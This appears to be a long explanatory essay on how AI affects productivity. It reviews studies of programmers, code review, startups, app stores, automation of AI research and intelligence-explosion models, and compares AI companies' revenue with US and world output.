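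### Programmers who let AI write the code

Automating one task can also make a worker worse at another. In Philip Trammell's model, a programmer who lets AI write her code finds the code harder to debug, so she saves less time than expected. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers who use AI learn less about the code they produce.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote two features with Trio, a set of programming tools that was new to them. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, while the rest coded by hand. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. The AI users finished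 about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The quiz scores are good evidence that a worker who skips a task loses some understanding, as Trammell assumes. But Shen and Tamkin did not measure how long anyone took to debug AI-written code, which determines the time saved in his model. If debugging speed fell in proportion to the scores, the programmer in his example would need 5.4 hours for debugging instead of four. She would still save 2.6 hours of her eight-hour day.

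She might also be able to avoid the loss. Seven participants asked the assistant only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged at least 65 per cent on the quiz and were the second-fastest group, after the one that left all the coding to AI. Twelve others, who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, averaged below 40 per cent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in ability or interest from the start.

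Participants took the quiz minutes after the work, so their scores are weak evidence about their skills a year later. They were also learning an unfamiliar tool, whereas in routine work people already know most of what they need. However, Anthropic expects more autonomous coding tools to affect learning more than the assistant in the experiment did.

### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows AI's effect through the stages of software production, and Demirer also worked on the earlier chaining study. The paper uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It also uses Microsoft's records of AI use to help determine when each developer adopted a tool.

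Programmers write lines of code in files and save related changes together as a "commit". They send a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. A release is a finished version that people can install. The table shows average activity after programmers adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

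| Stage | Activity compared with before | Do AI agents produce this? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | Yes |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | Yes |
| Commits | 2.8 times | Yes |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | Yes |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | No |
| Releases | 1.3 times | No |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. The increase was much smaller for files than for lines of code, which may have little to do with bottlenecks, because AI can use many more lines than a person to do the same job. The smaller increase for projects than for pull requests is more informative, because it appears at the point where, according to Demirer, Musolff and Yang, agents stop producing the output themselves.

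The researchers compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same week of the previous year. Developers might start using a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To reduce this problem, they chose comparison developers who were active on the matching date and had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. They also ran the same test on coding tools without AI. The tools were not assigned at random, though, and the data omit much of the software that companies write for their own use.

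### What the losses imply for the models

Demirer, Musolff and Yang report that the attenuation fits an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. At this σ, a further increase in code adds very little to releases. The paper's formula and the rounded figures in the table imply that an unlimited number of pull requests would raise releases from 1.3 to about 1.34 times their old level, and an unlimited number of projects would raise them to about 1.6 times. Any larger gain would have to come from the work of preparing releases.

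This backloading is strong partly because Demirer, Musolff and Yang hold human effort at the later stages fixed when they calculate how much of a gain passes through. They acknowledge that developers would in practice move some of the time they save to other stages.

Amdahl's law can explain the same rise in releases even if developers put all the time they save into more work. If writing code used to take about a quarter of their time, making it 17 times faster would let them release only 30 per cent more software, because coding was a small part of the job. Commit and release counts fit both this explanation and a bottleneck that developers cannot relieve, but records of how developers spend their time could show which is right.

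The data contradict the most extreme version of the claim that partial automation adds little. In the fixed-proportions model with workers who cannot move, releases would not have risen until machines did the last task. A 30 per cent rise is much less than 180 per cent, but it would be a large gain for most industries.

### Reviewers at one software company

Code review is one of the stages that can hold up a software release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked this stage at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit engineers' spending on AI tools.

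The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In April 2026 the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold.

AI was probably not responsible for all of it. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of co-workers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Another method gives an average effect of only 14 per cent over the period, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers think this method understates a gain that grows with use.

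Pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many on average. Before the rise, 90% of the pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer were finished within about 63 hours. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

The company kept up mostly by giving people less to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

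These percentages give a rough measure of how much the bottleneck mattered. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold. If the company had still required comments on the same share of pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more of them than they did, the total could also have risen only 1.7-fold. It rose 3.1-fold, so relaxing one requirement near the end of the process let nearly twice as much work through.

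Whether this was a real gain depends on the quality of the code that people no longer checked. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and engineers who submitted AI-written changes were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs afterwards. But these measures would miss a security flaw that nobody had noticed. The study also has no data on releases or sales, so it cannot show how much customers gained. Merged pull requests were the company's official target, which gave engineers a reason to produce more of them. The researchers checked whether engineers were splitting their work into smaller pieces, but found that the typical pull request had become larger.

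Other evidence suggests thin review is common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers at these organisations wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not the code showed signs of AI use. About 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use still got a formal human review. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

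### Startups that reorganised around AI

Software developers lost most of their gain on individual tasks before it reached the product, but the reverse seems to have happened at a group of startups. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. The researchers told some of the startups how other firms had reorganised production around AI, which prompted those startups to look for uses in more parts of their own business.

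Firms that received this information found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the other firms, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5 per cent less outside investment than the other firms, and their demand for labour did not change.

A bottleneck model does not easily explain how 12 per cent more tasks could lead to 90 per cent more revenue. The firms may have found uses for AI that removed a bottleneck, such as a slow step in developing a product. Completing one such task could be worth far more than completing several others. The information may also have helped firms choose better products, in which case counting tasks would miss most of the benefit.

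Revenue is an unreliable measure of output in such a small group of startups. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. If nine out of ten firms gained nothing and one grew tenfold, average revenue would also be 1.9 times as high. Some of the extra revenue may have come at the expense of competitors outside the experiment, so the economy as a whole could have gained much less than the firms did.

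The experiment shows that a firm's gain depends on more than access to a capable AI system. Firms given information about where to use AI did better than firms that had to work it out themselves. This favours Christiano's view that new ways of organising work can get around a bottleneck, although the information did not lead the firms to do without people.

### Books and readers

Book publishing has a similar problem. Demirer, Musolff and Yang cite a 2026 study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while the books' average quality fell. The number of finished books rose much more than the number of finished software products did.

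The supply of books can grow quickly while their value to readers hardly changes, because a book is useful only if somebody reads it and AI does not give readers more hours in the day. If people spent the same total time on new books, tripling the number of titles would cut the average reading time per title by two thirds. Readers would benefit only if the larger choice helped them find books they preferred.

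App stores offer more direct evidence of this limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, less in Google's, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

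The researchers suggest that either the additional apps are poor or users need more time to find them. The distinction matters for growth because better AI could improve poor apps, while users might find good ones eventually without it. If people already have all the apps they want, neither better AI nor more time would help much, and even fully automating software production would add little to total use.

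### Other reasons for small gains

Slow learning could also cause early studies to understate the eventual gains. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by about 12 per cent on first using AI. It reached about 1.5 times its old level after three months and about twice that level after nine. A study that ended after a few weeks would have missed most of this increase. In projects created since 2022, AI raised output by 44 per cent on average, while the 12 per cent rise in older projects could have been due to chance.

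Much larger samples of programmers show smaller effects. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new functions, or small blocks of code, in US programs written in Python, but increased code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. This is consistent with the 180 per cent rise in commits among people who had adopted all three kinds of tool, because a large gain among heavy users can be a poor guide to the average programmer.

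Releases also come later than the code they contain. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures, autocomplete accounts for about 10 percentage points of the rise in releases, and agents that work alongside programmers account for about 20. That leaves almost nothing for agents that work alone, although they write whole pull requests. GitHub introduced its own autonomous agent only in May 2025, so some of the software it helped write may not have been released in time to count. Release counts also don't measure improvements in what each release contains.

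If much of the extra code has little value, the usual account of the losses is partly wrong, because a programmer who writes 17 times as many lines has not become 17 times as productive at coding. Her true gain might have been closer to 50 per cent from the beginning, and only a small part of it would then have disappeared before the release. Human bottlenecks would also be less important than they appear from the falling numbers in the table.

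### Jumps and the last human task

Some models in which firms automate tasks in blocks predict that a small improvement in AI can suddenly save much more time. He and colleagues looked for a rise in the company's output after three major model releases, but could not separate any such effect from the general increase in AI use. When they tested August 2025, a month with no major release, they found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases. Their data show a fairly steady gain for individual developers but can neither confirm nor exclude jumps caused by better models.

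None of these studies observes a process before and after machines take over its last human task. The cashiers still scanned the shopping, the programmers still decided what to build, and the startups wanted as many workers as before. The software company came closest when it let AI approve some changes without human review, but this removed people from only one late step, and it happened over many months. Aurora's driverless trucks remove the last person from the vehicle, but their shorter trips do not show how much more freight they carry in a year.

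Cost may be one reason such cases are hard to find. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that firms will often choose to leave part of a task to people even when machines could do all of it. Making an AI system fairly accurate can be cheap, but the last improvements cost far more. For example, if each halving of the error rate multiplied the cost by ten, a system with a 1 per cent error rate would cost a thousand times as much as one with an 8 per cent error rate. Paying a person to handle the difficult cases could be much cheaper.

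Li and colleagues tested this idea in a model of work that involves looking at things, such as inspecting products or reading images. They used a survey of 3,778 experts to estimate how accurate a machine would have to be at each of 420 tasks. In the model, individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the wages paid for these tasks. Most of the savings came from partial automation. The model estimates what firms should do to minimise costs rather than recording what they have done.

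In the model, much more of the work becomes worth automating if many firms share one system, because each firm pays only a small part of the development cost. People then keep only a small share of most tasks that firms automate. A shared system could also bring changes in different firms closer together in time. If an AI company paid for the last improvement in accuracy, all its customers could stop employing people for the remaining work at about the same time.

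## Evidence from AI laboratories

An AI company that fully automated its own research could speed up AI progress before the rest of the economy changed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. They also estimate that a single company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs. Christiano expected less warning before this kind of takeoff because so few people work in the field.

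Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at AI companies, think machines may take over AI research before most other work. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, many results are easy to measure, and the companies know their own methods well. AI research also produces better AI, so a jump in its productivity could remove bottlenecks in many other industries at about the same time.

### The tasks in AI research

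Suppose an AI research project takes ten days: one to think of an idea, four to write the code, four to run the experiments and one to judge the results. If AI did the coding and experiments instantly, the project would still take two days. Automating 80 per cent of the time therefore makes research at most five times faster, by Amdahl's law. If AI did that part ten times faster instead, the project would take 2.8 days.

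Computing time further limits how much AI can speed up a project. If two of the four experiment days are computing time, the project still takes four days after AI has taken over the coding and the experiments. Once AI can also choose ideas and judge results, the project takes two days, so automating these last human tasks only doubles the pace. A company could run several projects at once only if it had spare computers. Chan and colleagues note that the training run for a new model can take three months or more.

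### What the companies report

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. That fits the GitHub data, in which releases rose far less than lines of code.

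Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

On a separate measure, Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Anthropic staff calculated this share by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the time people spent on it and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published the totals but not the list of tasks or their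 ratings.

If AI took over 26 per cent of the staff's work and nothing else changed, the same people could do 35 per cent more, which is far less than four times as much. Both figures can be right, because the poll also includes AI's help with work that people still lead.

OpenAI and Google have said that they use AI in almost all of their technical work, but such wide use does not show how much they gain from it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a more specific claim by OpenAI, that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that OpenAI finds the work valuable, but the share could still be small, since a rise from 0.05 to 5 per cent would be a 100-fold increase. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that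 experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

All of these figures come from companies that sell the systems they are describing, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

AI progress has sped up on one measure, the length of task that AI can complete. Anthropic says this length doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. But METR's faster trend starts in 2023, two years before Claude wrote more than a few per cent of Anthropic's code. The number of staff at leading laboratories has also more than doubled each year since late 2022, by the estimates Tadepalli uses, which could explain some of the faster progress without any contribution from AI.

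### Research with and without a fixed goal

AI does best when people have already decided what counts as success. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

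In another Anthropic test, AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

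In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research tasks that had no fixed score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

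The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Both sets of authors rejected the results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model spent its whole budget in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same faults.

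Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Some of the study's lead researchers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research.

In the ten-task example, an AI that did one task badly became very useful once a person took over that task. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this arrangement, though the laboratories work more like this. If an author had stopped the agent after five hours and told it to use better data, they might have saved weeks of engineering.

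### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Jones and Tonetti's simulations contain a similar loop for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop inside AI research is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no increase in staff or computing. Their condition is:

return to research × response of research effort to better AI × response of AI's abilities to better algorithms > 1

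They set the first term at 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, using an index from Epoch AI to measure AI's abilities. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each one-point rise in the index would have to increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, their productivity has grown by about 9 per cent per point. Growth of 15 per cent per point would have required a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop does not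 yet sustain itself.

They also expect the gain per point to be rising, which an average over 16 points would not show. If researchers became 1.5 times as productive over the first eight points and four times as productive over all 16, the gain over the last eight would average 13 per cent per point.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computing that process uses, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too. They also think AI might get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at work in the wider economy.

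Tadepalli treats AI research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. The share that only people can do limits research output, however much AI labour the company has. The formula for this ceiling is the same as for an economy whose displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks. When AI can do 80 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is 5 times the output without AI if σ is 0, as in the Amdahl example. It is 10 times at Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 and 62 times at 0.61, the value that Tadepalli takes from GATE. Getting close to 62 would take an enormous amount of AI labour. At the same σ of 0.61, output would rise about tenfold if the company's AI did ten times as much work as its staff.

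In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating only if the human-only share shrinks fast enough and each computer does more research work as AI gets more efficient. Each condition has a score that must exceed 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for the shrinking human share and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases, though he warns that this is not the probability that progress will keep accelerating. Efficiency had the lower score in 80 per cent of cases.

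On these estimates, a shortage of AI labour is more likely than human-only tasks to stop the acceleration. Progress can accelerate without machines doing every task, as long as the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking.

That conclusion depends on how Tadepalli measures the human share. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and uses METR's data to estimate how fast that length is growing. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment worked for days on engineering and failed at decisions that a person might make in an hour. If AI is limited by its judgement, task length could greatly overstate how quickly the human share is shrinking.

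### Computing power in place of researchers

Tadepalli counts the computers that run AI researchers but not those that run their experiments. A million AI researchers would achieve little more than a thousand people if they had no computers to test their ideas on. They would achieve much more if careful thought could replace experiments, for example by showing which ideas to test on a small model with little computing power.

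In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity of substitution using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much more computing the companies used per employee as its price fell relative to wages.

Their main estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes. They then measured computing by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the largest current models. Those models had grown so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. This version gives a σ of about zero, so researchers and experiments would be needed in fixed proportions.

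The two values of σ have opposite implications for full automation. If a company gets a thousand times as much research labour but no more computing, and the two were equally important beforehand, research effort rises about 330-fold when σ is 2.58. It does not rise at all when σ is 0, if the company already had the right balance of labour and computing.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct data on how much computing went into research. They assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research computing and final training runs took 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates of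 σ could be wrong.

### A jump held back, or modest gains

There are two possible explanations for why eight times as much code has not made AI progress eight times faster. AI may be producing much more work than people can use, because people still have to choose ideas and check results. That surplus would become useful once machines could do those tasks too. Or writing code may always have been a small part of research, and computing power may limit the rest, in which case automating the last human tasks would add little.

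Anthropic's experience gives some support to the first explanation. Human code review has become a bottleneck there, and employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. But the company is already easing the bottleneck by having Claude review every proposed change before it is merged. It estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. If AI takes over judgement bit by bit in the same way, much of the surplus will come into use before the process is fully automated.

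The large gains so far also count against the claim that partial automation adds little. Even if Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain by a factor of two, they would still be producing twice as much as they would without AI. Full automation could bring a further jump, but its size depends heavily on whether researchers' work can substitute for computing power, which the available data cannot settle.

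Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could randomly give some teams more staff or computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, a sudden supply of AI researchers would not help much either.

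## Revenue, adoption and national output

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion, more than five times as much as a year earlier. US output per hour of work rose by 2.1 per cent over the same year, slightly less than its average since 2019. One would expect both figures whether the gains from AI arrive gradually or late, because the two companies' revenue is still less than a thousandth of world output.

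### What AI companies earn

AI companies often publicise a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). A run rate can mislead because it may multiply one unusually good month by twelve.

Anthropic published better figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives revenue of $4.59 billion for all of 2025 and about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion for the second. Four times the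 second-quarter figure is about $46 billion, so the run rate in May was about right.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140 per cent between the first and second quarters to about 47 per cent between the second and third. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would still increase 4.7-fold in a year.

OpenAI's figures are less reliable, because they come mostly from unnamed people. One of them put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second quarter (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026). In September, Mills (*Scoop*, 2026) reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. But *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly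 20 per cent below the company's forecast. The lower figure fits better with quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

At the third-quarter rate, the two companies' combined revenue is about $108 billion a year. World output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), so their revenue equals about 0.09 per cent of it. Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI, but even five times as much revenue would be less than half a per cent of world output. The tens of trillions of dollars that Christiano associated with a slow takeoff are at least 90 times the two companies' current revenue.

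### Why revenue differs from output

GDP counts value added, which is what a company sells minus what it buys from other companies. Mint reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by 329 per cent, or $14.4 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $19 billion. Subtracting that from revenue of $33 billion leaves less than half. The rest is still output, but of the companies that supply the computing, so adding Anthropic's revenue to theirs would count it twice.

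Fees to resellers take a further share of revenue. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who bought its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). These companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic counts the whole bill as revenue, which makes its revenue look larger compared with competitors that count only what they keep. The fees it paid to these companies rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, an increase equal to about a sixth of its revenue for the half-year.

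National output depends more on what customers do with AI than on how much they spend on it. A clinic that pays for software instead of a receptionist may treat no more patients than before. Some customers are AI companies themselves. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers.

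Revenue can also be lower than the value AI contributes. Only about 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Those who pay may receive far more than they spend: if AI does $50 worth of work for $2, revenue rises by only $2. Revenue also excludes work that AI companies do for themselves with their own models, such as the 90 per cent of contributions to Anthropic's code that Claude wrote in September.

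Competition can widen the gap between AI companies' revenue and the work their models do. OpenAI has cut its prices sharply, and in October it introduced a model at half the price of two of its other models. If the price of AI work halves and customers buy 50 per cent more of it, revenue falls by a quarter even though machines are doing more work. OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November therefore does not show how much work its models did. People familiar with the matter blamed the flat revenue on a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2.

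### Adoption without much effect on output

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks if they have used AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share that had rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. Use is more common among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated a recent average of 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 per cent for those with 20 to 49.

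These figures cannot be used to extend a longer trend because the bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and since then it has asked about AI used in any part of the business. It reworded the question again after early October 2026.

The share of US businesses using AI rose about 1.4-fold while Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about eightfold, from roughly $2 billion at the end of 2025. Some of that revenue growth came from abroad or at competitors' expense, but much of it must have come from customers who used AI more heavily. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers provided about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a few firms use AI intensively and most use it lightly or not at all, AI companies could grow rapidly while total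 output changes little.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and the results support this picture. Sixty-nine per cent of the executives' firms were using AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The paper first appeared in February 2026, so its results predate most of this year's growth in revenue.

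On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, with output rising by 0.8 per cent and employment falling by 0.7 per cent. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from higher output and half from lower employment.

A later Goldman Sachs survey, in August 2026, found wider use among small firms, but the 2,473 businesses surveyed were not typical because their owners had attended the bank's training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their main operations. Among users, 93 per cent reported some benefit and 84 per cent reported no change in their workforce. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because an owner can save time with AI without selling any more.

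### Investment and productivity in the United States

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. It was the fastest quarter in three years, but single quarters vary a lot. Growth was 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 per cent in the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). A month earlier, the bureau had estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at only 3.4 per cent.

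AI contributed to this growth, largely because companies were building the equipment to run it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent and spending on software at 9.6 per cent. This spending counts towards GDP when companies build and install the equipment, even if nobody uses it.

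Imports cancel part of the effect. If a company installs a $100 server that contains $70 of foreign chips, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and US output rises by only $30.

Rising share prices also contributed to growth. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) attributes much of the rise in consumer spending to richer households, whose wealth had grown with the stock market before a recent fall in AI shares. Investors who expect AI to be profitable can therefore feel richer and spend more, which raises GDP now even if AI has not helped anyone produce more.

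Output per hour of work is a better place to look for the economic value of automation. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, as output grew at 3.7 per cent and hours hardly changed, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.1 per cent. It has grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Most of that improvement came before AI companies had much revenue.

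The 2.1 per cent figure is probably slightly too low because it predates the upward revision to GDP, which could add about a quarter of a point. Even with that addition, it would be unremarkable. It is also an imperfect measure of AI's contribution, since more equipment of any kind raises output per hour. The productivity J-curve could also be lowering the figure for now.

If the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey are right, AI will add just under half a percentage point a year to productivity. Growth moves by several points from one quarter to the next, so confirming a change of that size would take years.

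Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. In the task model, that could mean machines are taking over new tasks quickly, though higher profits unrelated to AI would have the same effect. If tasks that only people can do were already limiting what AI adds to output, and firms were competing for those people, labour's share should rise.

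### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

Suppose AI revenue starts at $100 billion a year, close to what Anthropic and OpenAI earn now, and grows a hundredfold. The table assumes that world output would otherwise stay at $118 trillion and that every extra dollar of revenue adds a dollar of output.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Time to reach $10 trillion | Date, starting from the third quarter of 2026 | First year in which AI adds more than 1% to world output | Added to world output in the last 12 months |
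|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2 years | 2028 | Year 2 | 7.6% |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | Late 2030 | Year 3 | 5.6% |
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 2033 | Year 5 | 4.2% |

In Christiano's example of threefold annual growth, AI adds about 0.2 per cent to world output in the first year, 0.5 per cent in the second, 1.5 per cent in the third and 4.6 per cent in the fourth. GDP growth would look ordinary for two years and then rise quickly even without bottlenecks, so ordinary growth today is weak evidence for bottlenecks. Over the past year, the two companies' annualised revenue rose by about $90 billion. Even if all of that had been new output, it would have added less than a tenth of a per cent to the world total.

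Fast revenue growth is equally weak evidence against bottlenecks. AI companies' worldwide revenue is so small that GDP would look much the same whether or not their customers were producing more.

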